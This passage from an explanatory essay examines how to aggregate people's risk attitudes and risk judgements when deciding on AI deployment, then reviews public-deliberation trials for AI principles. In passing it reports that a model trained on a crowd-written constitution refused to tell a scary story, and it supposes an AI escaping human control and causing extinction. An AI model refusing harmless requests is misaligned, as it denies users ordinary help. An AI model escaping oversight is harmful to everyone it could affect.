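The dilemma assumes that we can judge an outcome from the welfare it contains, a view called *welfarism*. Cibinel (2024) questions this with the same two patients, but now the numbers measure welfare and the patients need not be neutral about risk.

If both patients are bold, they prefer a medicine that completely cures one of them, but leaves to chance which one, over a medicine that partially cures both. Ex ante Pareto then makes the first medicine the better choice, so at least one of its two possible outcomes must be better than two partial cures. These outcomes are equally good, since they differ only in who recovers, so both must be better than two partial cures. If both patients are cautious, the same reasoning shows that two partial cures are better. Each outcome gives the patients the same welfare in both cases, so something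 other than welfare must affect how good the outcomes are.

An observer who accepts this can choose X without violating statewise dominance. For example, she could hold that if the system fails, giving 4 to cautious Southside and nothing to Northside is better than giving 6 to bold Northside and nothing to Southside.

This approach has a drawback in choices that involve no risk. Suppose two patients are equally ill and there is only one dose of a medicine that is certain to work. An observer of this kind may have to give it to the patient who dislikes risk. Cibinel proved that every theory that respects people's risk attitudes in this way either has a consequence like this or fails to respect the value of welfare in at least one important sense.

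A possible defence starts with a bold person and a cautious person who are equally likely to face bad or good times and don't yet know which. In bad times both will be at 0, and the observer can raise one of them to 2. In good times both will be at 8, and she can raise one to 10. If she always flips a coin to choose whom to help, each person has an equal chance of 0, 2, 8 or 10. If she helps the cautious person in bad times and the bold person in good times, the cautious person gets 2 or 8 and the bold person gets 0 or 10.

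Both prefer the second policy because, with the risk functions above, it raises the value of the cautious person's prospects from 2.75 to 3.5 and the bold person's from 6.98 to 7.07. So everybody can want a rule in advance even if it treats people differently in riskless cases. This works only if the rule covers many situations and people can expect to face both kinds. A bold patient who meets the observer once, in bad times, doesn't benefit from the rule.

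Ignoring risk attitudes in riskless cases can also conflict with people's preferences about risk, even when we assess individuals one at a time. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) give a short proof in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*. Suppose a risk-neutral person and a cautious person each compare a sure income of 5 with an even chance of 10 or nothing. If risk attitudes are irrelevant when there is no risk, the two people are equally well off at any given income, including the sure 5. They will therefore be equally well off whatever the gamble pays, so by statewise dominance they are equally well off while facing it. Since the neutral person is as well off with the gamble as with the sure 5, the cautious person must be too, even though she prefers the 5.

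One way out that Fleurbaey and Zuber consider is to value each gamble at the sure amount the person would accept in its place, and to give up statewise dominance between people with different risk attitudes. Suppose a cautious person has an even chance of 12 or 2 and would accept a sure 4.5 instead. A bold person, whose gamble pays 10 or 0 in the same two states, would want a sure 7.1. An observer using these values to decide who needed help would count the cautious person as worse off, although she will end up 2 ahead in either state.

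### Judging by complaints

Cibinel (2022) proposes choosing by considering the complaints people could make. If the health service picks X and the system fails, Northside gets nothing, but the service gave it the gamble it preferred. If the service picks Y and the system fails, Southside gets nothing from a gamble it did not want. If the service picks Y and the system works, Northside can complain that it missed a chance at 10 that it would have taken. X is therefore easier to justify to each town.

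This also weakens the statewise dominance argument for Y. Y produces more total welfare in each state, but if a justified complaint makes an outcome worse, a higher total is not enough to make the outcome better.

The approach fits the common view that accepting a gamble changes what a person can fairly object to. But it means that two people who are equally ill can have different claims on the health service because of what they once preferred. It also depends on knowing who accepted which gamble. A cautious resident of Northside never agreed to the gamble, and can still object to it even if the neighbours were willing to take it. When people who must share a risk disagree about it, somebody will have a complaint whatever the service does, and the service will need a way to compare complaints.

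### Adopting the average risk attitude

Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, revisits Sen's objection that utility mixes up welfare with attitudes to risk. The paper separates the two by assuming that a person's attitude to risks in welfare is the same at every level of welfare. For instance, if an even chance of 1 or 2 units is as good for her as a sure 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a sure 2.4. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi's approach implicitly makes society neutral about risks to welfare, whatever its members' attitudes, and proposes that society adopt their average attitude instead.

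This would determine how cautious the health service should be when one option has a higher average total and another has a safer total, but it would not resolve Blessenohl's dilemma. Y has the higher total in both states, so if the service adds up welfare first and then applies the average risk attitude to the totals, it will choose Y however cautious that attitude is, even though everyone prefers the other option.

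Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, shows that this is part of a wider problem. It seems natural to require that a society become more cautious when all its members do. Hayashi proved that, if everyone fits expected utility theory, an observer can satisfy both this requirement and ex ante Pareto only by copying one person's preferences. Which person may depend on how people rank sure outcomes, but as long as those rankings stay the same, nobody else's risk attitude matters.

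Under the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem, society can become more willing to take a risk when its members become more cautious. Suppose society weights two people equally and can either give them sure incomes of 9 and 1 or choose a policy with a 95% chance of giving each of them 4.5 and a 5% chance of giving them nothing. If both people are risk-neutral, we can use their incomes as their utilities. The sure incomes are then worth 9 + 1 = 10 and the policy is worth 0.95 × (4.5 + 4.5) = 8.55, so society refuses the risk. If both people become cautious, so that each person's utility is the square root of income, the sure incomes are worth 3 + 1 = 4 and the policy is worth 0.95 × (2.12 + 2.12) = 4.03. Society now takes the risk because the square roots also make the sum favour equal incomes.

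Hayashi sees two ways for society to avoid copying one person. It can let people's risk attitudes influence how it judges outcomes that involve no risk, as in Cibinel's 2024 paper. Or it can stop treating risk attitudes as a matter of taste for which each person is responsible, which weakens the case for ex ante Pareto even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

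## Arguments for giving some people's risk judgements more weight

Harsanyi proved that a rational observer who respects unanimity must use a weighted sum of people's utilities, but his theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights are the obvious choice. The main reasons for unequal ones are that some people know more about a danger, would lose more from it, have predicted more accurately, or would accept less risk. A reason to give someone's estimates more weight may not be a reason to give their welfare more weight. For example, the health service could trust an engineer's estimate of missed illnesses more than a resident's and still count both people's health equally.

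### Expert estimates and public fears

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that public fears are often mistaken. For instance, people judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, so they tend to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. Sunstein wanted agencies insulated from politics to make more of the decisions about risk, using cost-benefit analysis.

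This method takes the facts from experts but tries to take the values from the public. Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year for $1,000 more in pay. Ten thousand such workers receive an extra $10 million in total, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so an analyst values preventing a death at $10 million. If experts expect the symptom checker to cause two extra deaths and save $50 million, the analyst counts the deaths as a $20 million cost and recommends release. Southside thinks missed illnesses are 100 times as likely, so it expects 200 deaths, which the same calculation values at $2 billion.

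In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that Sunstein had left out culture. Members of the public disagree with each other about climate change, guns and nuclear power, whereas if mental shortcuts caused most disputes about risk, the public would be on one side and the experts on the other. Kahan and colleagues argued that people's fears express their cultural worldviews, and that expert cost-benefit analysis therefore "systematically detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society".

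In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's knowledge and reasoning. On this view, a false belief about a chemical is still an error of fact, not a value, even if a person's friends share it. Sunstein wrote that officials should respect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact" (quoted by the Cultural Cognition Project).

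In their reply, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing such perceptions, but conceded that democracy does not require respect for every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken. That concession brings the two sides closer than the exchange suggests, because both allow officials to correct some beliefs and defer to some values.

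The health service could try to separate mistakes from values by asking Southside's residents what they would want if the experts' figure were right. If a resident would then say yes, she was objecting to the number, and the experts deserve more weight on that point. Someone who would still say no because she wants to talk to a doctor has made no factual error. The $10 million per death doesn't measure her objection either, since it comes from workers' choices about dangerous jobs. People may struggle to imagine believing a figure from a service they distrust, but asking them is better than treating the whole vote as either a mistake or a value.

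The Cultural Cognition Project spent the next decade testing Sunstein's diagnosis. In several of its surveys, the people who scored highest on measures of careful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. If shortcuts were the problem, they should have been the least divided. Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that reasoning skill itself makes people more biased. Even if it does, Sunstein's case for ignoring factual errors holds, because a careful reasoner can still be wrong. But the evidence does count against the hope that more reflection would lead the public to agree with the experts.

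Kahan (2005), one of Sunstein's critics, offered another defence of him in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, suggesting that cost-benefit reasoning is valuable because it avoids cultural conflict. When officials argue about deaths and dollars, no group has to see the law endorse a rival's way of life. This would be a reason to rely on expert analysis even if the experts were only slightly better informed. But cost-benefit reasoning avoids conflict only while both sides see the experts as neutral, and in the experiment with invented scientists, people mostly accepted as experts those who agreed with their side.

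### Bias in both low and high ratings

Experts have worldviews too. *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (Kahan and Braman, 2005) describes a study in which scientists judged the methods of an invented experiment on extrasensory perception. Those told that the experiment had found evidence of extrasensory perception rated its methods as poor, while those told that it had found none rated the same methods as good. The paper also cites research in which worldviews predicted the risk judgements of scientists who specialise in risk assessment.

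The first result is weaker evidence against giving experts extra weight than it seems. Scientists have good reason to suspect an experiment that contradicts most of what they know, so their scepticism could be a sensible use of prior evidence. The second result is a stronger objection, though it doesn't show that experts are as biased as everyone else.

An expert's overall verdict also depends on how they weigh risk against benefit. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, academic AI experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Their knowledge might justify seeing less risk, but it doesn't obviously justify giving risk less weight, since someone can know how a model works without knowing how many missed illnesses are acceptable in exchange for a shorter queue. A developer who consults experts should therefore ask them for probabilities,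 and ask the people affected how to weigh the risks against the benefits.

If identity-protective cognition is real, hierarchical white men have a motive to deny that industry is dangerous, and egalitarians have a motive to believe that it is. The same men can also be motivated to see more risk, since the hierarchical individualists who were relaxed about climate change in 2013 were unusually worried about restrictions on handguns. A rule that discounted these men's low ratings as motivated would also have to discount their fears, and treat their opponents' judgements the same way.

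Knowing that someone has a motive to call a technology safe or dangerous doesn't tell us which it is. Suppose that, whatever the true risk, everyone in Northside would call the symptom checker safe and everyone in Southside would call it dangerous. Neither town's answer would be evidence about the system. Ignoring only Northside would leave the service with Southside's bias, and averaging the two towns' answers would produce a number that depended on how strongly each town was biased. The service could correct for a bias of known size, but it would need to know the true risk to measure the bias.

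It could instead look for evidence that doesn't depend on either town's judgement, such as the number of illnesses the system misses in a trial. Otherwise it has to decide who is biased. Kahan and Braman point out that people tend to see their own group's beliefs as objective and to attribute their opponents' beliefs to bias, which psychologists call naïve realism. A developer who sorts raters into biased and unbiased is therefore likely to find most of the bias among people who disagree with the developer.

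### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey defend a different reason for unequal weight, which is that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Many people already accept something like this when they let a town run its own parks without consulting the rest of the country.

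Suppose 60 residents would each gain 1 from the symptom checker and 40 would each lose 3. If everyone has one vote, the proposal passes 60 to 40, although total welfare falls by 60. If votes are weighted by stakes, the proposal fails because the opponents have 40 × 3 = 120 votes and the supporters have 60. When there are two options, the stakes are accurate and people vote in their own interest, the option with more total welfare always wins under this rule, because the vote compares the supporters' total gain with the opponents' total loss. Weighting by stakes would also have kept Pell Grants in the college-admissions chatbot's answers, since the few students who needed the money had so much more to gain.

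Another argument for giving exposed people more weight is that they know more about the danger. A Southside resident may know that the last bus to the nearest hospital leaves at six, something no engineer thought to ask about. But this knowledge is mostly about how bad a failure would be. Living far from a hospital doesn't teach anyone how often the software misses a tumour. In Houston, people with a higher estimated cancer risk from industrial pollution were only slightly more worried than others, so exposure is at best a rough guide to who will notice a hazard. The argument supports giving exposed people more say about how bad a failure would be, and much less about how likely it is.

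The principle does not always favour caution. A patient who has waited months for an appointment has a large stake in releasing the system. An investor who would lose $10 million if the service rejected it also has a large stake, in one sense. To avoid giving the investor thousands of votes, we have to measure stakes by how much a loss would damage someone's life, which is much harder to observe than money. If the service asks people to state their own stakes, they have a reason to exaggerate.

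### Harms that would reach everyone

Stakes are hardest to measure when a harm would affect everyone, as it would if an AI system escaped human control and caused human extinction. Everyone alive would die, so on one natural reading everyone has the same stake, and proportionality means one person, one vote. That is still demanding, because it would give people in every country a say over decisions that a few companies and governments now make.

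Other ways of measuring people's stakes give very different weights. If we count years of life, a 20-year-old who expects 60 more years has six times the stake of an 80-year-old who expects ten. If we count future people whose births a disaster would prevent, they may have most of the stakes, and somebody alive today would have to vote on their behalf.

Stakes also depend on probability, which is often what people disagree about. Suppose two people would each gain 1 from a new AI system whether or not it caused a catastrophe, and would each lose 100 if it did. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The first expects to lose (0.1 × 100) − 1 = 9, and the second expects to gain 1 − (0.001 × 100) = 0.9. If their votes are weighted by these amounts, the pessimist has ten times the voting power because of a disputed forecast.

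Using one official probability for everybody would avoid this, but whoever chose the number would largely decide the vote, because both people have a stake in going ahead at 0.1% and in stopping at 10%. Counting only the size of the possible loss would give them equal votes, but it would also treat a one-in-a-billion catastrophe the same as a likely one. Proportionality therefore works best when differences in exposure are large and easy to check, such as whether someone has a local hospital, and helps little in deciding whether to believe someone who fears extinction.

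### Shifting weight towards better forecasters

Forecasts can prove right or wrong. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch studied two parties with different goals and beliefs who build one machine to act for both of them over time. They want an efficient policy, meaning that no alternative looks better to one party without looking worse to the other. Critch showed that such a machine must evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predicted events.

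The rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 100%. Suppose Northside and Southside start with equal weights. Northside thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious incident with the symptom checker this year, and Southside thinks the chance is 20%.

| | Northside | Southside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weight | 50% | 50% |
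| Weight × probability, if there is an incident | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| New weight after an incident | 5% | 95% |
| Weight × probability, if the year is quiet | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 |
| New weight after a quiet year | 55% | 45% |

Both towns can want this arrangement in advance because it works like a bet. Northside gives up influence in a situation it considers very unlikely in exchange for more influence in the one it expects, and Southside willingly takes the other side. A machine that kept the weights at 50–50 would rule out a trade that both towns consider worthwhile.

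However, the trade depends on conflicting beliefs, as did the agreement over which town would get the doctors. Anyone who thinks society need not honour such agreements can reject Critch's efficiency requirement, and therefore the shift in weight. Critch's result is most convincing when the parties actually negotiate and either could walk away.

Another objection is that the weights apply to people's interests as well as their forecasts. After an incident, the machine would give Northside's welfare a weight of 5%, so a child in Northside would get less help because the town's adults had been too optimistic. The health service can avoid this by weighting only the forecasts. If it first considers the two forecasts equally likely to be right, Bayes' rule also gives Northside's 5% and Southside's 95% after an incident. The service would then rely mostly on Southside's estimate of the danger but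 still count everyone's health equally.

This is a good way to handle incidents that happen often enough to test forecasts. It fails for unprecedented catastrophes because all the evidence before the first one comes from quiet years, and each quiet year moves weight towards the optimist. If Southside is right about the 20%, there is still a 51% chance that the first three years will be quiet, after which Northside would hold 65% of the weight. After 14 quiet years it would hold 95%. A single incident would then bring the towns back to about equal weights, but that would be too late to matter if the incident killed everyone.

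With rarer events, we learn very little from years without a catastrophe. If one party puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 1%, ten such years shift the weights only from 50–50 to about 52–48. Scoring the parties on smaller events, such as near misses or failures in tests, would give faster feedback. But someone who predicts ordinary software faults well may have no special knowledge of extinction risk, and a pessimist may expect few warning signs before a disaster. The parties would have to agree beforehand on which smaller events should change their minds.

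The surveys of group differences can't provide a track record either, because a rating such as "moderate risk" is not a probability and can't be scored against what later happened. The low ratings that white men gave in 1992–93 may have been more accurate than other people's for some hazards and less accurate for others.

### A cautious default when choosing for others

Forecasts can't settle how much risk people should take. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) defends a rule for deciding this that in effect gives extra weight to the most cautious reasonable people. Buchak imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice will slightly relieve a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm.

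The acquaintance could reasonably choose either. But Buchak thinks that if you don't know which he would choose, you should give him ice, even if you would take the heat yourself. If you know how much risk he would accept, you should choose as he would. She calls this the Risk Principle. When people's attitudes are unknown, it requires you to choose for them using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, which rules out the attitude of someone so afraid of accidents that she never leaves home.

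A majority is not enough to override this default. If most people like chocolate ice cream, you have a reason to buy chocolate for someone whose tastes you don't know. But if most people would risk the heat and a sizeable minority would not, Buchak thinks you still shouldn't risk it for him. If he ends up in intense pain, he can complain that you took a chance he would have refused, while someone who gets the wrong ice cream has no such complaint about how you chose.

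Mogensen reports that, in Buchak's later work, the most caution that is reasonable is roughly that of someone who cares five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. This person gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of one-sixth, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth about 1.7 to her. If the health service didn't know its patients' attitudes, it would have to keep the doctors whenever they guaranteed a welfare above 1.7. A risk-neutral service would release the system unless the doctors guaranteed more than 5.

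Buchak uses the same principle to argue for giving more weight to the interests of people who are worse off. She asks which society people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. In one society, 20% of people have a welfare of 1, 50% have 4, 29% have 6 and 1% have 7. In the other, everyone has 4. The unequal society has a slightly higher average, 4.01. But a cautious person who squares the probabilities, as in the earlier examples, values a random place in it at 3.10 and so chooses the equal society. Since nobody behind the veil knows anyone's risk attitude, Buchak has everyone choose cautiously.

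### Objections to the cautious default

Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, surveys the alternatives using a choice between two treatments. One is certain to cost a patient two years of life. The other has a 10% chance of costing her 18 years and otherwise costs her nothing, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-neutral person would take the second, and a cautious one might prefer the first. Someone who has to choose for the patient could follow any of these rules:

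| Position | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Permissive | Use any rational risk attitude, including your own |
| Required | Use one particular attitude, whatever the patient's is |
| Deferential | Use the patient's attitude, or your best guess at it |

Buchak thinks a decision-maker should defer to the patient's attitude to risk when it is known and be cautious when it isn't. The philosopher Luc Bovens disagrees about the first case, arguing that a decision-maker may reasonably be more cautious than the patient would be, because the decision-maker has to answer for a bad result. Intuitions alone won't settle the disagreement. According to a meta-analysis that Thoma cites, people's choices for others have little to do with what they predict those others would choose, and are more cautious than usual in some settings and bolder in others.

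Thoma's main criticism of the default is that Buchak doesn't explain why only excessive risk gives people grounds for complaint. If the acquaintance had a spasm, he could complain that you left him in pain when heat would have cured him. One reply is that a person's possible futures are like different people, and we should give priority to whichever would be worst off. But Thoma points out that this reasoning would also justify caution when we know the person wants to take the risk, and Buchak rejects caution in that case.

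The default is also least attractive for people who are already badly off. Lisa Hecht argues that a risky choice can be permissible if it offers someone a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. A patient with no doctor might reasonably want an unreliable symptom checker, since the safer option leaves her with nothing. But Jonker, another philosopher whom Thoma cites, thinks people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution. Either position can be plausible, depending on whether the gamble could lift someone out of a bad situation or make it worse.

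Whether we should defer to risk attitudes at all depends on whether they are goals in themselves or only ways of pursuing goals. Suppose the doctor picks the gamble for a cautious patient and she loses no years of life. If she cared only about years of life, she got everything she wanted, but if she also valued not being exposed to the risk, the doctor deprived her of that even though the gamble turned out well. Buchak's own theory treats risk attitudes as ways of pursuing goals. Thoma argues that this makes deference harder to justify by appeal to the patient's good, though respect for her autonomy might still support it.

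Contractualists, who hold that rules must be justifiable to each person, face a similar problem with public risks. According to Thoma, Tobey Scharding argued in 2021 that honouring everyone's risk attitude would be unworkable, and proposed that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude would find it acceptable. Suppose half the population is as bold as Northside in Blessenohl's dilemma and half is as cautious as Southside. The bold half gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.71 and the cautious half gives it 0.25. The average is 0.48, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 4.8. If the doctors guaranteed 4, Scharding's standard would allow the release, which Buchak's default would forbid.

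Scharding's standard gives everyone's attitude some influence and doesn't let a small minority block a useful technology. But it is hard to see how the standard justifies the risk to the cautious half, who would give up a sure 4 for a gamble they value at 2.5. A service that can identify people's attitudes and offer the system only to some of them doesn't need an average. The average is more useful when everyone must face the same risk.

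### People who may never exist

Buchak has extended the default to decisions that mainly affect future people, such as climate policy, because we don't know what risks they would accept. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applied this reasoning to human extinction. Suppose survival has an 80% chance of producing a total welfare of 10 and a 20% chance of producing −30, while extinction produces 0. Survival is worth 2 on average, but with the cautious risk function it is worth −30 + (0.64 × 40) = −4.4, so someone who wants to maximise total welfare and must choose cautiously should prefer extinction. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to doubt that we should set priorities by following such arguments regardless of their conclusions.

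Mogensen objects that respecting people's risk attitudes requires working out what each person's own prospects are worth to her and then adding up those values. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies caution to the totals. In Mogensen's example, two equally cautious people, Afryea and Beom-seok, face a lottery with 100 tickets. The table uses welfare numbers in place of Mogensen's sums of money.

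| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option E | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 2, Beom-seok 1 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 1 |
| Option F | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 2 | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 0 |

The totals are the same whichever ticket wins, so someone who applies caution to the totals has no reason to prefer either option. But Afryea values E at 0.99 and F at 1, and Beom-seok values E at 0.012 and F at 0.02, so both prefer F. Pettigrew replies that we need to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, not the decision itself. Mogensen is unconvinced, because it would be odd to tell them both that we had respected their caution when we chose the option neither wanted.

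The individual method fails for future people because many of them will exist in only some outcomes. To value someone's prospects, we need to know how well off she would be in every outcome, and Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where she never exists. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out most of the long-run future. We could also give non-existence a welfare of 0, as some philosophers do, though Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who doesn't exist has any level of welfare.

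These objections weaken the claim that respect for future people's unknown attitudes requires us to be cautious about AI. Reducing the risk of extinction may still be very important, but the case for it would have to rest on the value of what might be lost or on the interests of people alive now. The objections don't affect the default when a health service chooses for its present patients.

### Race and gender as substitutes for other differences

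None of these arguments justifies giving someone's judgement more weight because of race or gender itself. At most, a group's members might be more exposed, more cautious or better informed on average, and race and gender are poor measures of all three. A developer who wants to know how cautious people are can ask them a few questions about risk, which would also identify cautious men who would be missed if gender were used as the measure.

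Group differences also vary by hazard. Suppose a company had decided, based on the surveys from the 1990s, to count nonwhite people's answers twice because they saw more danger in technology. In Pew's February 2026 survey, this rule would have lowered the share of negative answers about AI from about 40% to 39%, because white adults are now the more negative group.

The case for using race or gender is stronger when the harm targets a group. Black raters were about twice as likely as white raters to object to the chatbot's cheerful reply about a lynching tree, and Black users are more exposed to that kind of insult than white users. Even here, being a target of the harm is what justifies the extra weight, so the same raters' views on nuclear waste would not receive it.

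Exposure and past discrimination are hard to measure, so knowing raters' race can give a developer information that a questionnaire misses. Satterfield and colleagues' measures of vulnerability and injustice, for instance, accounted for only about half of the racial gap in risk ratings. The developer therefore has a good reason to recruit enough people from each group to detect a disagreement, which is different from giving their votes extra weight. If Black raters object to an image that everyone else approves, the developer can ask them why and may learn about a harm it had overlooked. Counting their votes twice might block the image without revealing what was wrong with it.

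## Trials of public deliberation about AI

Asking people why they object is one step towards deliberation. Discussion could narrow the disagreement between Northside and Southside if Southside's residents learned that the symptom checker misses fewer illnesses than they feared. It could widen the disagreement if residents talked only to others from their own town. It could also change people's reasons without changing the vote. Southside's residents might come to accept the official estimate of missed illnesses but still vote no because nobody has promised to withdraw a failing system. Knowing this would help the health service, which could make that promise.

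The AI trials provide only partial evidence about this. Most were about how chatbots should behave, which is only partly a question about danger, and in some of the best-known trials, participants never spoke to each other.

### A constitution chosen by agreement across groups

Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the American public to write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform. The project was closer to a vote than to a deliberation, because participants could agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements but did not discuss them, and nobody measured how their views changed.

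Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything off topic. The researchers then grouped participants by how they had voted. One algorithm placed people on a map so that those who voted alike were close together, and another divided the map into clusters. It found two, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid participants. Each statement's score came from multiplying the two groups' estimated levels of support:

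group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. The table applies this cut-off to three invented statements about the symptom checker.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Overall support | Score | Result |
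| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It should give clear answers | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| It should warn users that it can miss serious illnesses | 100% | 40% | 79% | 0.40 | Dropped |
| It should tell users to see a doctor before acting on its advice | 45% | 95% | 63% | 0.43 | Dropped |

To pass, a statement needs about 85% support in each of the two groups, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous. A warning with 79% support can fail, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates the agreement required when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

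The rule therefore excludes any warning that only one group supports, however good the evidence for it and however much that group has to lose. It also excludes permissions that only one group supports, but it still favours the group that is content with the model's default behaviour. The model has to answer medical questions either way, and it will do so according to its earlier training and the remaining principles, one of which is to be as helpful as possible.

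Anthropic's constitution included a warning against giving medical advice or appearing to have medical authority. The public constitution has no close equivalent. The nearest public proposal that Huang and colleagues list, "AI should not give advice", failed because few people in either group supported it.

The rule also removed a disagreement about values by rejecting both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues did not measure cultural worldview, but these two statements closely resemble the ends of Kahan's scale from individualist to communitarian. If Kahan is right that this difference shapes what people consider dangerous, the rule left out one of the main sources of disagreement about risk.

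Huang and colleagues found little polarisation overall. Opinion on the median statement was about as lopsided as an 87–13 split. But many statements were as general as "The AI should tell the truth", and people who accept a general principle can be surprised by its effects in practice. The public constitution included an instruction to choose the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused to tell a scary story.

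The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The survey company could not track race, and the researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. They also chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and the danger of claiming to speak for a group, so nobody would have noticed if the rule had overridden a group's objection. Suppose Black participants made up 12% of each cluster and all of them rejected a statement that 97% of everyone else supported. The statement would still score 0.73 and enter the constitution. The rule protects people who vote differently on many statements, but a group that objects to only one may not form its own cluster.

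Anthropic's blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes training two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. Neither model was the Claude that customers used, but Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 credits the project with one new principle in Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights. The effect of a single principle is uncertain because, according to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had not yet studied how closely a model follows any particular one.

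A second American project from 2023 did check its results by group. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. They also looked for statements with support across groups, but they added expert revisions and a final public vote. The vote matters because it let people who disliked the result say so. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the finished guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every group they checked, including by gender, race and political party.

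### OpenAI's Model Spec

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

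The participants varied in age, gender, race and education, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the agreement rate for each group. An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed at about that rate, or that a fifth of participants agreed 60% of the time and the rest 85%. OpenAI acknowledges that such divisions matter but leaves them to later research, and it has published the data for that purpose.

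According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), this exercise led OpenAI to revise its policy wording on political content, but OpenAI did not accept proposals to allow erotica or political messages tailored to particular audiences. Its reviewers considered dangers, such as mass manipulation, that participants had no reason to think about when they judged one answer at a time. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that the company's judgement prevailed when it and the public differed about a risk.

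Participants worked alone here too, and OpenAI says people would need more context and time to deliberate before they could weigh one principle against another.

### Stanford's forum with Meta

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, in which a sample of the population answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts with opposing views, and then answers the survey again. The participants don't have to reach a joint verdict.

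Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford ran such a poll on chatbots with Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in four countries who discussed 38 proposals over a weekend. A control group of 1,108 people only answered the surveys. The table shows the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact.

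| Country | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |

People in all four countries became more positive, but the gap between Brazilians and Americans hardly changed, from 27.8 points to 27.3. Each country held its discussions separately, so Americans never heard the Brazilians' arguments. These figures don't subtract any change in the control group, so the discussions may not account for all of the increase.

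The reasons behind people's views also shifted, as participants gave more weight to some dangers and less to others. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, even as more people saw AI as positive. In Brazil, the share who thought chatbots would stop students thinking critically fell by about 7 points.

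Chang and colleagues break down their results by gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not by race or worldview. They conclude that gaps between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally narrowed. In the United States, for example, users began 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, and the gap then narrowed slightly. But the gap over whether chatbots should be able to say offensive things widened in Brazil, where non-users became less supportive after the discussions, and widened slightly in Spain.

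Some of the largest gaps in the report are unreliable. Before the discussions, Spaniards with only a primary education were 30 to 40 points less likely than others to want chatbots to be predictable, but they made up only about 1% of the Spanish sample, or some four to six people.

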